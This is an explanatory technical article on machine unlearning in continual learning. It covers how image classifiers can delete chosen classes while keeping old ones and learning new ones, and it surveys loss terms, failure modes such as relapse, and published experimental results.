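# Machine unlearning inside continual learning: deleting some classes while keeping old ones and learning new ones

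## What does it mean to delete, keep and add classes in one training sequence?

In continual learning, data arrives in stages, and a model learns from each batch without retraining on everything that came before. Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model that has already learned from them. Since 2021, researchers have published a small literature on doing both in one model. The model stays in use while requests come in one after another. Each request may require it to drop some classes, learn others, or both, while keeping the rest of its abilities intact. Most of the experiments use image classifiers of modest size.

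For example, a model might recognise thirty classes of object, numbered 0 to 29, and receive a request to delete classes 0 to 9, keep 10 to 29, and learn ten new ones, 30 to 39.

One reason to delete classes is legal. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and deleting a photograph from a disk does not undo what a network has learned from it. Another reason is that some classes are no longer needed. *Learning with Selective Forgetting* (Shibata, Irie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face-recognition gate at an office, which no longer needs to recognize people who have left for other jobs. This paper was the first to bring deliberate deletion into continual learning. Its method ties each class to a synthetic image, called a "mnemonic code", which later training can leave out. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and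 Stone, 2022) made privacy part of the problem's definition. In its example, a service robot helps its owner through a medical treatment, and the owner later wants no trace of it that a visiting friend could find. The paper's method, CLPU-DER++, trains a separate network for each task that may have to be deleted.

*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) describes a remote-surgery system that learns from surgeon A in its first month and surgeon B in its second. In the third month, surgeon C starts work and a patient from an earlier operation asks for their data to be removed, so the system has to learn and delete at the same time. Training since that operation may have reused the weights that the patient's data shaped.

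### Features, logits and losses

A classifier of the usual kind has two parts. A stack of layers turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its features. On top of that sits one row of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$, and the product of the row and the features is the raw score of the class, its logit:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x).$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

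For instance, softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities always sum to one, lowering the probability of a deleted class raises the total probability of the other classes.

Training lowers a loss by moving every weight a little way against its gradient, again and again. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$:

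$$\ell = -\log p_y = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y.$$

With the three logits above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Cross-entropy needs only a label. To compare two whole distributions $p$ and $q$, one uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

which is zero only when the two agree on every class. It lets one model learn to imitate another, including the other's hesitations between similar classes.

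Learning classes 30 to 39 means adding ten rows of weights to the output layer, and deleting classes 0 to 9 could mean removing ten rows. Those changes are easy, but the layers below are harder to handle because all the classes share them. Vahedifar and colleagues scored every weight in a network by its importance to the data being kept and to the data being deleted. Weights that served only the deleted data made up 0.06% of the network, while weights important to both made up between 59% and 95% of the part in use.

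### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Suppose someone trains the thirty-class model only on pictures of classes 30 to 39. The loss doesn't depend on how well the model still does on classes 10 to 29, so gradient descent raises the new logits on every image and shifts the shared features towards the new classes. The resulting unwanted loss of old abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

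There are three standard remedies, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, showed that representative methods of these kinds fit a single objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\text{new data}) + \alpha\, D_\Phi\big(o_\theta(x), \hat{o}\big) + \beta\, D_\Psi\big(\theta, \theta_{\text{old}}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $o_\theta(x)$ is its outputs, and $\hat{o}$ is the outputs it ought to keep. The second term limits how much the outputs change, and the third does the same for the weights. Both $D$s are Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes KL divergence and squared distance.

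Replay keeps a small store of old examples, the replay buffer, and mixes them into later training. The second term is then a loss on the buffer. A variant called Dark Experience Replay stores the old logits with the images and penalises the squared distance between the old and current logits.

Distillation keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the update and penalises divergence between the copy's outputs and the new model's. It can use any available images, so it does not strictly need old ones.

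The third remedy leaves outputs alone and makes important weights stiff. In Elastic Weight Consolidation, the best-known version, the penalty is

$$\beta \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,\text{old}})^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the old data's log-likelihood with respect to weight $i$. If a small nudge to a weight would do much harm to the old classes, $F_i$ is large and the weight barely moves.

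These remedies can protect old classes so well that they also hinder deletion. Shibata and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in a hundred classes, into five tasks of twenty classes, and marked 30% of the classes in each task for later deletion. With no protection, accuracy on the classes to keep averaged 39.7%. Distillation from the previous model raised it to 79.1%, but accuracy on the classes marked for deletion then fell by only 9.7 points, against 74.6 points without protection. Ordinary distillation preserves whatever the old model could do, including recognizing the classes that should go. A replay buffer likewise holds pictures of those classes, and a weight penalty pulls the network back towards the weights it had when it learned them. Each remedy therefore has to exclude the classes marked for deletion from its protection.

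### Unlearning and the retrain reference

Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015, for models trained once on a fixed data set $D$. This data set consists of $D_f$, the part to delete, and $D_r$, the remainder. The obvious way to delete $D_f$ is to discard the model and train a new one on $D_r$. This takes a lot of computation, and in continual learning it is often impossible because the old data are no longer available. The model that retraining would produce is still the standard for judging unlearning, and is called the retrain reference.

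Liu and colleagues state the strict version. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $R$ the deletion procedure. Deletion is exact if, for every data set and every part one might remove,

$$R\big(D, A(D), D_f\big) \overset{d}{=} A(D_r),$$

where the $d$ means "has the same distribution as". The comparison is between distributions because training is random: two runs on identical data end with different weights. A looser version, which they take from earlier work, allows a factor. No set of possible models may be more than $1/\delta$ times as likely after deletion as after retraining.

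Neither definition is enough by itself. If a training procedure returns the same constant function whatever the data, doing nothing counts as exact deletion, but the model is useless. Serious formulations therefore pair a condition on the deleted data with one on the retained data.

### The joint problem

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BID-LoRA*, write the joint problem as a recursion. At step $t$ the current model meets three sets of data: $D_f^{(t)}$ to delete, $D_r^{(t)}$ to retain and $D_{\text{new}}^{(t)}$ to learn. An update procedure $\mathcal{F}$ turns the old model into the next one:

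$$\mathcal{M}^{(t)} = \mathcal{F}\big(\mathcal{M}^{(t-1)}, D_f^{(t)}, D_r^{(t)}, D_{\text{new}}^{(t)}\big).$$

The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. On the data of every deletion so far, $D_f^{(i)}$ for all $i \le t$, accuracy is at most $1/C$, the rate of blind guessing among $C$ classes.
2. On the retained classes, accuracy is close to that of a reference model trained directly on the target classes.
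3. On the new classes, accuracy is likewise close to the reference.

Before the first request, the model in the example does well on classes 0 to 29 and cannot identify classes 30 to 39. Afterwards, it should do well on classes 10 to 39 and score at most about 3% on classes 0 to 9, which is chance level with thirty current classes. The field's basic measures are accuracy on the deleted classes (here 0 to 9), the retained classes (10 to 29) and the new classes (30 to 39).

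The words "for all $i \le t$" in the first condition carry much of the difficulty. Let the requests go on in the same pattern, as they do in the sliding ten-class cycles that Rachapudi and colleagues use for testing:

| Request | Delete | Retain | Learn | Must be gone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–9 | 10–29 | 30–39 | 0–9 |
| 2 | 10–19 | 20–39 | 40–49 | 0–19 |
| 3 | 20–29 | 30–49 | 50–59 | 0–29 |

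A class can be new at one step, retained at the next and deleted later. After three requests, none of the original classes is left, and the number of classes the model must not recognise equals the number it must recognise. Requests 2 and 3 don't involve the deleted classes 0 to 9, but training on those requests can still make the model recognise them again, which is called a relapse.

Deleted classes can relapse even if the model learns no new classes. Related work studies sequences that only delete classes, starting from a fully trained model. *CATA* (2026) reports that accuracy on a class drops sharply when it is deleted, then partly recovers as later classes are deleted. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) works in the same setting. Knowledge erosion corresponds to a failure of the second condition above, and forgetting reversal to a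 failure of the first.

Some work uses unlearning for purposes other than meeting erasure requests. In the refresh learning of Wang and colleagues, the model first unlearns the data it is currently training on and then relearns them, with the aim of remembering more. Their analysis finds that this steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, where models tend to generalise better. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) does remove outdated data, but its purpose is to keep the model accurate on current data as the stream changes. Neither line of work needs the guarantee that an erasure request requires.

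### Which reference, and what may the learner consult?

Papers that share this general picture differ on two points that affect how one should read their results.

First, "retrained" can mean two things when the data came in stages. *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines the reference as a model trained all at once on everything the original model was asked to learn, minus what it was asked to delete. In the example, that is one joint run on classes 10 to 39. Liu and colleagues instead repeat the training sequence without the deleted tasks, so their reference model learns classes 10 to 29 and then 30 to 39. That model also shows some catastrophic forgetting of classes 10 to 29. The joint reference is therefore a stricter standard for retention, while the sequential one isolates the effect of the deletion.

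The second point is what the learner has to hand when a request arrives.

| Formulation | Unit of deletion | Available at the request | Standard for the deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibata and colleagues | Chosen classes within a task | Synthetic codes, no original images of past tasks | The model gives a wrong label |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole tasks marked "temporary" in advance | A small store of examples per task | Same distribution as if never learned |
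| Huang and colleagues | Classes from any task, or single examples | The data to delete and a replay buffer | Outputs close to the joint reference |
| Rachapudi and colleagues | Chosen classes | The data to delete and a buffer of at least 10% of the retained data | Accuracy at or below chance |
| Vahedifar and colleagues | A class, a subclass or single examples | The data to delete and a small retained subset | Small gap to the retrain reference |

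Three of the five methods need the data that is to be deleted, at least until the deletion is finished. Liu and colleagues' method gives the strictest guarantee in the table, but it requires a user to say beforehand which tasks might later need to be deleted.

### Two ways of testing

Researchers test continual learners in one of two ways. In the class-incremental test, the model gets an image and chooses among all the classes seen so far. In the task-incremental test, it also gets the image's task label and chooses only among that task's classes. For a picture of class 34 in the example, the model chooses among thirty live classes in the first test and ten in the second.

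Results differ greatly between the task-incremental and class-incremental tests. On CIFAR-100 learned in sequence, the method of Vahedifar and colleagues reaches 85.4% in the first and 33.2% in the second, and the best method in their comparison reaches 87.0% and 34.3%. Shibata and colleagues worked in the task-incremental setting, with a separate output layer for each task, while Huang and colleagues use the class-incremental one, so a retention figure of 80% means quite different things in the two papers. The test also changes what counts as chance on a deleted class, and one in ten is a much looser limit than one in thirty.

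### A class, a subclass or a single picture

So far, "delete" has meant removing a whole class, including its label. Subclass deletion removes a group of examples within a class but keeps their label. For example, a model may have to forget everything it learned from poodles while keeping the class "dog". Instance deletion removes individual examples, such as one person's photographs scattered across many classes.

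The right result differs for each, and retraining a model without the deleted data shows by how much. Vahedifar and colleagues measured accuracy on that data before deletion and after such retraining. They used two image collections and their own recordings of twenty people operating a virtual tool through a device that gives touch feedback. In the recordings, a class is one action by one person, and a subclass is one of that person's four repetitions of it. The figures below are for a small convolutional network.

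| Accuracy on the deleted data, before → retrained without them | Whole class | Subclass | Single examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% → 0% | 94.6% → 25.4% | 99.9% → 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0% → 0% | 77.0% → 23.3% | 99.1% → 69.5% |
| Touch recordings | 72.9% → 0% | 96.3% → 86.3% | 99.5% → 78.6% |

A model trained without a label cannot output it, which explains the zeros. A model trained without poodles will still label some of them as dogs, and a model trained without one particular photograph of a cat will usually classify it correctly because it was trained on other cats. Accuracy on the deleted data depends on how closely the remaining data resemble them. Repetitions of a hand movement are similar, so the reference, trained on three of them, scores 86% on the missing fourth.

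Driving accuracy on the deleted data to zero is therefore the wrong goal for subclasses and single examples. A model that scored 0% on the deleted photographs in CIFAR-100 would score nearly seventy points below the reference, and would not behave like a model trained only on the remaining data.

### Why zero accuracy is a weak condition

For whole classes, zero accuracy is the right target, but it is too easy to reach. Removing rows 0 to 9 from the output layer, or setting their logits to minus infinity so that they receive no probability, brings accuracy on the deleted classes to zero without any further training. The features are unchanged and may still separate class 3 from class 4 as well as before, so anyone with a few images of the deleted classes could fit new output rows on top of them. Vahedifar and colleagues note that masking in their own teacher model removes the output probability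 of the deleted classes but leaves their influence on training in place.

Low accuracy can also reveal a deletion. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to the definition of Shibata and colleagues, under which a deleted class should get a wrong label. Suppose a model has learned two related tasks and has to delete one. A model that had learned only the other task would still have some skill at the deleted one, so performance at or below random guessing would show that the model had once learned it.

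They tested this on handwritten digits, where each task shows the same ten digits at a different rotation. They trained five models without the deleted tasks and five that learned and then deleted them, and compared the models' outputs on those tasks using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. Two models never trained on the tasks differed by 0.08 on average. After deletion with Shibata and colleagues' method, the distance to those models was 0.65, and no comparison fell within the usual variation between runs.

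Matching the retrain reference requires more than misclassifying images of deleted classes. The reference assigns probability to the remaining classes that look similar, so it might classify a deleted truck as a bus. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all thirty live classes, or always avoids the most similar one, also has zero accuracy on the deleted classes, but its outputs follow a different pattern. Even a model that matches the reference's accuracy may still be vulnerable to membership inference, which attempts to determine from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data.

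Which condition is needed depends on the reason for the deletion. The owner of the service robot needs the stronger one, because no one should be able to tell that the deleted class was ever learned. The weaker one might be enough for the office gate, but it doesn't determine what happens when a former employee turns up. A classifier that must always choose among its current classes will identify that person as a current employee, and so would the retrain reference. Keeping the gate shut requires a separate rule for rejecting unfamiliar faces.

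## Why not alternate an ordinary continual learner with an ordinary unlearning method?

Existing continual learning and unlearning methods interfere with each other when they are alternated, with one handling requests to learn and the other handling requests to delete. A continual learner can preserve the deleted class along with the rest, as distillation did in Shibata and colleagues' experiment. Unlearning methods change weights that the retained classes need, and most were designed for a single deletion with no training afterwards.

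### An old teacher restores the deleted class

Take a classifier with three classes, truck, bus and car, and suppose a request deletes "truck". The next request brings new data, and the continual learner uses distillation to protect "bus" and "car". Its teacher is a copy of the model saved before the deletion. The distillation loss is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is the teacher's probabilities and $p$ the student's, and its gradient with respect to a logit is simple:

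$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_c} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = p_c - q_c.$$

For a photograph of a bus, the numbers might be these:

| | Truck (deleted) | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $q$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Student, $p$ | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, $p - q$ | −0.29 | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| Direction of the logit | up | down | down |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the truck logit rises. A single step of size 1 on the logits raises the probability of "truck" from 0.010 to 0.017, and training keeps pushing it up until it is back at 0.30.

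Training on this photograph of a bus also changes how the model classifies trucks. With learning rate $\eta$, the step adds $0.29\,\eta\,h(x)$ to the output row for "truck" and subtracts $0.25\,\eta\,h(x)$ from the row for "bus". On a photograph $x'$ of a truck, the truck logit then rises by $0.54\,\eta\,h(x)\cdot h(x')$ relative to the bus logit, which is positive if trucks and buses have similar features. The continual learner can thus relearn "truck" without any pictures of trucks. An output mask on the teacher, which leaves "truck" out of its softmax, prevents this because the teacher's targets become 0, 0.86 and 0.14, and the truck logit falls slightly.

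### Anchors, buffers and shared weights

A penalty anchored to the old weights has a similar effect. Suppose the deletion moved a weight from 0.8 to 0.1, but Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) still anchors it at 0.8. The gradient of the penalty is $2\beta F_i(\theta_i - 0.8)$, where $F_i$ is the weight's importance score, so each step closes a fixed fraction of the gap unless the gradient from the new data opposes it. At 1% per step, a hundred steps bring the weight back to 0.54. Weights with a large $F_i$ return fastest, and if $F_i$ was computed on data that included trucks, these include the weights that mattered most for trucks. Moving the anchor to the new weights removes the pull, but the importance scores also need to be recomputed without the deleted data.

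A replay buffer that still holds labelled trucks is worse than an old teacher. The target for "truck" on those pictures is 1, so the gradient on its logit is −0.99 instead of −0.29. Removing the truck pictures is easy, but in Dark Experience Replay with a shared output layer, a bus picture saved before the deletion still carries its old truck logit, and matching that logit has the same effect as the old teacher.

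Deletion can also damage the classes the model should keep. Making the model fail on trucks can mean altering the wheel and window features it also uses to recognize buses. *I-CARE* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, calls such harm to related concepts "interference". If the continual learner then uses the damaged model as its new teacher, it will preserve the damage.

Finally, a deletion may suppress a class without destroying the features the model learned for it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) recovered classes that standard unlearning methods had reduced to 0% accuracy. If the features survive, later training on similar objects can strengthen them until the model recognises the class again.

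### Relapse and damage over thirty requests

Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, combined six unlearning methods with DER++, a version of Dark Experience Replay that also trains on the labels in the buffer. After each deletion they removed the deleted task's examples from the buffer, so the failures they found were not caused by replaying those examples. They split Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into twenty tasks of ten classes. The model then received 18 requests to learn a task and 12 to delete one, in random order. Testing was task-incremental, meaning the model was given the task each image came from and had to choose among its ten classes, so chance accuracy was 10%.

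The experiment followed one task, Task 0, through the whole sequence. The model learned it at the second request. The third request deleted a different task, and accuracy on Task 0 dropped sharply with all six methods. It partly recovered at the next learning step, because the buffer still held examples of Task 0, and later deletions pushed it down again. Three of the methods had accidentally reduced it to chance before the 22nd request, which was to delete Task 0. Two others barely lowered it even when the request was to delete Task 0. Accuracy on Task 0 rose again during the five learning requests that ended the sequence, except with one method, which had already wrecked the entire model.

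The buffer no longer held any examples of Task 0, so the recovery must have come through the layers that all tasks share. Adhikari and colleagues attribute the recovery to later tasks that resemble Task 0. Replaying the retained tasks might also have caused it by repairing features that Task 0 used, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

They ran shorter sequences on CIFAR-100, with ten tasks learned and five of them deleted. One sequence ended with a learning request and another with a deletion request. The table gives average accuracy at the end of each sequence, over three runs.

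| Method paired with DER++ | How it deletes | Retained tasks: ends with learning / deletion | Deleted tasks: ends with learning / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadTeacher | Distils from a random network on the deleted data | 61.8% / 52.8% | 14.6% / 14.6% |
| SCRUB | Moves outputs on the deleted data away from the old model's | 29.5% / 10.0% | 10.1% / 10.0% |
| SalUn | Trains the most relevant weights on random labels | 66.6% / 57.9% | 44.9% / 48.1% |
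| JiT | Smooths outputs around the deleted examples | 65.9% / 55.2% | 43.9% / 46.8% |
| GKT | Uses generated samples instead of real ones | 57.1% / 11.9% | 10.7% / 12.7% |
| SSD | Shrinks weights important to the deleted data | 43.3% / 10.0% | 10.0% / 10.4% |
| Retraining on retained tasks | – | 62.9% / 62.5% | 9.7% / 9.8% |

The harm to retained tasks is the larger problem. With GKT, retained accuracy was 57% in one sequence and 12% in the other. The sequences differ in more than their last request, but the gap fits what happened to Task 0, where each deletion lowered accuracy and replay then partly restored it. A model in use has to work after every request, including deletions, so the lower figures matter more.

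Relapse is harder to judge from these results. The four methods that deleted effectively left accuracy on the deleted tasks at 10% to 15%, close to chance. SalUn and JiT left it at 44% to 48%, mostly because they had never removed those tasks. Adhikari and colleagues score relapse as the absolute difference between a deleted task's accuracy just after its deletion and its accuracy at the end of the sequence. In the sequence that ended with learning, SalUn scored 9.2 points, so its accuracy on the deleted tasks must still have averaged at least 35% immediately after deletion.

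Because the score is an absolute difference, it also counts further falls in accuracy as relapse. BadTeacher scored 23.6 points, more than its final accuracy of 14.6%. If all of that had been recovery, accuracy after deletion would have been below zero, so some of the tasks must have kept getting worse after their deletion. SCRUB scored only 0.5 because it had ruined the model. The history of Task 0 is better evidence that relapse happens than the average scores are.

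Changing the continual learner did not solve the problem. Adhikari and colleagues also paired JiT and GKT with a network that generates separate weights for each task, the same design they used in their own method, UnCLe. In the sequence that ended with a deletion, retained accuracy was 28% with JiT and 10% with GKT, compared with 58% for UnCLe.

### Four pairings and "knowledge leakage"

Rachapudi and colleagues varied both halves of the combination. They tested four pairings over repeated cycles of learning and deletion, using vision transformers on CIFAR-100 and on a collection of a hundred people's faces:

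- ER-ACE, a replay method that limits how far new classes disturb old ones, with GS-LoRA, which deletes through small added matrices.
- ER-AML, a close relative of ER-ACE, also with GS-LoRA.
- DER++ with a method that first corrupts a class using noise and then repairs the rest of the model.
- EWC with SalUn.

Accuracy on the retained classes fell progressively with all four. Rachapudi and colleagues published the curves without a table of values, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with other work. They call this gradual loss of the model's original knowledge over repeated cycles "knowledge leakage", and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting because it is slow.

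Speed is a poor criterion, however. As *I-CARE* explains, researchers measure catastrophic forgetting by testing the model on every earlier task after each stage of training, which detects gradual losses as well as sudden ones. The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Rachapudi and colleagues did not run the same learners without deletions, so ordinary catastrophic forgetting could account for much of it. The retained classes also change at every step of their six-step protocol, so scores may fall partly because the later classes are harder.

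Another weakness of their leakage measure, the drop in overall accuracy from the first step to the last, is that it can make a less accurate method look better. On CIFAR-100, their own method lost 2.5 points and UniCLUN, an earlier joint method, lost only 0.04, but UniCLUN was less accurate at all six steps.

There is better evidence that deletion itself does harm. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo took a model trained on CIFAR-100 and deleted three classes in each of three rounds, with no new learning in between. With SSD, average accuracy on the retained classes was 68% after the first round, 54% after the second and 38% after the third, though it varied widely between runs. Retrained models and SCRUB both stayed at about 77%. SalUn kept its retained accuracy steady at about 72%, but accuracy on the first three deleted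 classes rose from 1% to 16% when the next three were deleted. *CATA* reports a similar recovery when successive deletions are merged by plain averaging, with accuracy on the first deleted class staying at 0% for three steps and reaching 16% by the fifth. *DISCERN* (2026) therefore treats preventing such recoveries as a separate objective.

So "knowledge leakage" is probably a mixture of catastrophic forgetting during learning and damage during deletion, and the four pairings don't show how much each contributes. The missing control, a run without deletion, is simple to add. Vahedifar and colleagues included it for their own joint method on five CIFAR-100 tasks, and average accuracy was 72.65% without a deletion and 72.55% with one.

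### What a careful combination fixes

Some of these faults come from careless bookkeeping, and Vahedifar and colleagues also tested pairings that avoid it. They trained a model on three tasks of twenty classes, deleted one class with an unlearning method, reset the distillation teacher or the EWC anchor to the edited model, and then trained on two more tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a standard distillation method, did well with SalUn: accuracy on the deleted class was 4.4% after deletion and 2.3% at the end. Average accuracy was 69.9%, about two points below the retrain reference.

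Resetting cannot fix a failed deletion, such as that of EWC with SCRUB, which left accuracy on the deleted class at 69%. Deletion is also less reliable over longer sequences. Over twenty tasks with three deletions, LwF with SalUn left accuracy on the second deleted class at 17%, and it rose to 28% by the end, while accuracy on the other two fell. Vahedifar and colleagues did not retune the methods for this longer test, so better settings might have helped.

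A reset also copies any damage from the deletion into the new teacher. In a separate test of their own method, deletion lowered retained accuracy from 71.6% to 69.5%. Repair with the edited model as teacher raised it to 71.6%, and repair with the old teacher, its deleted class masked, raised it to 73.1%. Accuracy on the deleted class stayed at 0% in both cases.

Masking is not available when the deleted examples share a label with retained ones. Vahedifar and colleagues deleted one subclass from a broader class, which cut accuracy on that subclass from 75% to 35%. Repair with the old teacher raised it back to 76%. Training on the rest of the broader class was enough to restore accuracy even without the old teacher. Repair raised it to 72% with a teacher that had never seen the subclass and to 78% with no teacher, so the old teacher was not the main cause.

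Some recovery is correct here, since retrained models averaged 56% on the subclass over ten runs. At the end of the sequence, LwF with SalUn was closest to that figure, at 47%, while the joint method with its usual repair was at 79%. The ranking is uncertain because results varied by 14 to 29 points between runs. Still, the joint design showed no advantage over a careful pairing on this test.

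## Which loss terms remove a class, keep the others and add new ones?

A joint method usually trains on a weighted sum of three losses, one for each job:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{learn}}(D_{\text{new}}) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(D_r) + \lambda_D\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{delete}}(D_f).$$

The learning term is normally cross-entropy on the new classes. The retention term is replay, distillation or a weight penalty, limited to the retained classes. The deletion term varies most between methods. Setting the deletion weight $\lambda_D$ to zero gives ordinary continual learning, and setting the learning weight $\lambda_L$ to zero gives unlearning with some protection for the retained classes.

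A large $\lambda_R$ protects the retained classes, but the model then learns new classes more slowly and forgets less of the deleted ones. A large $\lambda_L$ favours the new classes and a large $\lambda_D$ favours deletion, but both make the model worse on the retained classes. Learning and deletion conflict less with each other, because cross-entropy on the new images lowers the logits of all other classes, including the deleted ones.

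The conflict is more severe when the retained and deleted classes look similar to the network. Let $g_R$ and $g_D$ be the gradients of the cross-entropy on the retained and the deleted data. A training step of size $\eta$ on the retained data changes the loss on the deleted data by about $-\eta\, g_R \cdot g_D$. If the dot product is positive, as is likely when buses are retained and trucks are deleted, training on buses also makes the model better at trucks. Likewise, raising the loss on trucks raises it on buses. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), this dot product also determines the minimum harm that a given amount of deletion does to performance on the retained data.

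The weights can change during training. Huang and colleagues start from the KL divergence between the joint reference and the current model, and split it into parts for retained, new and deleted data. Nobody has the reference model, so they approximate the direction towards it. The result is gradient descent on the retained and new data and gradient ascent on the deleted data. The pushes from the new and deleted data shrink to zero as the model approaches the reference. In practice, at step $k$ of $K$, each of the $N$ deleted images gets the weight

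$$\varepsilon_i = \Big(1-\frac{k}{K}\Big)\, N\, \frac{\ell_i^{-\lambda}}{\sum_j \ell_j^{-\lambda}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the current loss on the image and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weight depends on it. If $\lambda = 1$ and two images have losses of 0.1 and 2, the one with the lower loss gets twenty times the weight. Training therefore concentrates on the deleted images that the model still recognises.

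### Five deletion terms and their gradients

Suppose a model must forget the class "truck". Shown a photograph of a truck, it currently gives probabilities of 0.90 for "truck", 0.08 for "bus" and 0.02 for "car". The table compares the gradients of five deletion losses with respect to the truck logit, both now and later in training, when the probabilities would be 0.01, 0.85 and 0.14. A positive gradient means that training lowers the logit.

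| Deletion term | Target for truck, bus, car | Gradient at 0.90 | Gradient at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss | None | +0.10 | +0.99 |
| Wrong label, here "car" | 0, 0, 1 | +0.90 | +0.01 |
| Uniform output | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | +0.57 | −0.32 |
| Untrained teacher | For example 0.36, 0.31, 0.33 | +0.54 | −0.35 |
| The model's own output without "truck" | At first 0, 0.80, 0.20 | +0.90 | +0.01 |

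Gradient ascent raises the loss on the deleted data, which means minimising $\log p_y$, where $y$ is the deleted class. The gradient on that class's logit is $1-p_y$, which is small while the model is confident in the class and largest when $p_y$ is near zero. Since $\log p_y$ has no lower bound, training never converges.

The gradient on a logit cannot exceed 1, but the gradients on the weights multiply it by features and other weights, which can keep growing. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that both weights and gradients can diverge as a result. In the language-model experiments of *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), plain gradient ascent made the loss on retained data explode within tens of steps, and the model eventually produced noise. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a smaller step size for deletion than for retention, which limits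 the danger. The schedule of Huang and colleagues also helps by weakening gradient ascent over time. The problem gets worse with repeated requests. In the deletion-only sequences of *CATA*, gradient ascent removed more than fine-tuning on the retained data did, but it noticeably harmed the retained classes, especially in longer sequences.

The other four losses have a target distribution $q$, and their gradient on each logit is $p_c - q_c$, as in distillation. *CE-U* (Yang, 2025) proposed the last one in the table for language models. Its target is the model's current output with the true label removed and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to one. For a single example, its gradient points in the same direction as that of gradient ascent but is $p_y/(1-p_y)$ times as large. That factor is 9 at the first point in the table and 0.01 at the second, so the gradient is large at first and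 shrinks as the model forgets the class.

Training on a wrong label also has an end point, but if each deleted image keeps one random label, the network has to memorise an arbitrary answer for every image to reach it. Drawing a fresh label from all the classes at each step gives, on average, the same gradient as a uniform target. A uniform target gives the deleted class a share of the probability, so in the second state of the example it raises the truck logit again. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) argues that labels chosen without regard to what the model knows are hard to learn, which can leave the deletion incomplete and require extra computation. Maximising the entropy of the output also aims for uniformity, but it keeps updating the model even when the output is nearly uniform. For language models, *BLADE* (2026) therefore switches the loss off once entropy reaches a chosen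 fraction of its maximum.

### The bad teacher

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, took the target from a randomly initialised network, the "bad teacher". The student starts as a copy of the trained model. On retained images it imitates the trained model $T$, and on deleted images it imitates the bad teacher $B$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = (1-u)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + u\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big),$$

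with $u=1$ for deleted images and $u=0$ for the rest. The aim is random output instead of zero accuracy, which can expose a deletion.

An untrained network usually gives nearly uniform output, with slightly higher probabilities for some arbitrary classes. In the table above, the teacher gives "truck" the highest probability, so a student that copied it perfectly would still classify the photograph as a truck, with a probability of 36%. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* averages the outputs of several untrained teachers, which evens out these differences, and then corrects for the remaining bias.

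Chundawat and colleagues tested the method on subclasses, where a model retrained without the deleted data still has some accuracy on it. With a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, accuracy on rocket images fell from 82% to 2%, compared with 3% after retraining. On sea images it fell from 97% to 84%, compared with 83%. Accuracy on the retained data stayed within 1.6 percentage points of retraining in all five tests. A vision transformer matched retraining less closely, with 17% accuracy on rockets, compared with 9% after retraining, and 77% on babies, compared with 92%.

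Deletion with the bad teacher also made the outputs too random. On the ResNet's deleted rocket pictures, a membership inference attack scored 0.52 against the retrained model and 0.00 against the model after deletion. Chundawat and colleagues treat a lower score as better, but a large gap in either direction shows that the model differs from the retrained one.

The method can also leave traces in a model's features. *RULER* (2026) applied a variant with only the bad teacher to tabular data. The variant passed the tests on outputs, but when 1% of the records were deleted, it moved those records further from the retained ones in feature space than any of the four other approximate methods did.

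### The output of a retrained model

None of these targets describes what a model does with a class it has never seen. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained a CIFAR-10 model without automobiles and found that it classified most of them as trucks. They turned this into a test. For each model, they fitted a simple classifier to the truck logit that separates real trucks from other retained classes. Then they counted how many automobile pictures this classifier took for trucks:

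| How the model lost "automobile" | Automobiles with a truck-like logit |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 76.7% |
| Random labels | 35.2% |
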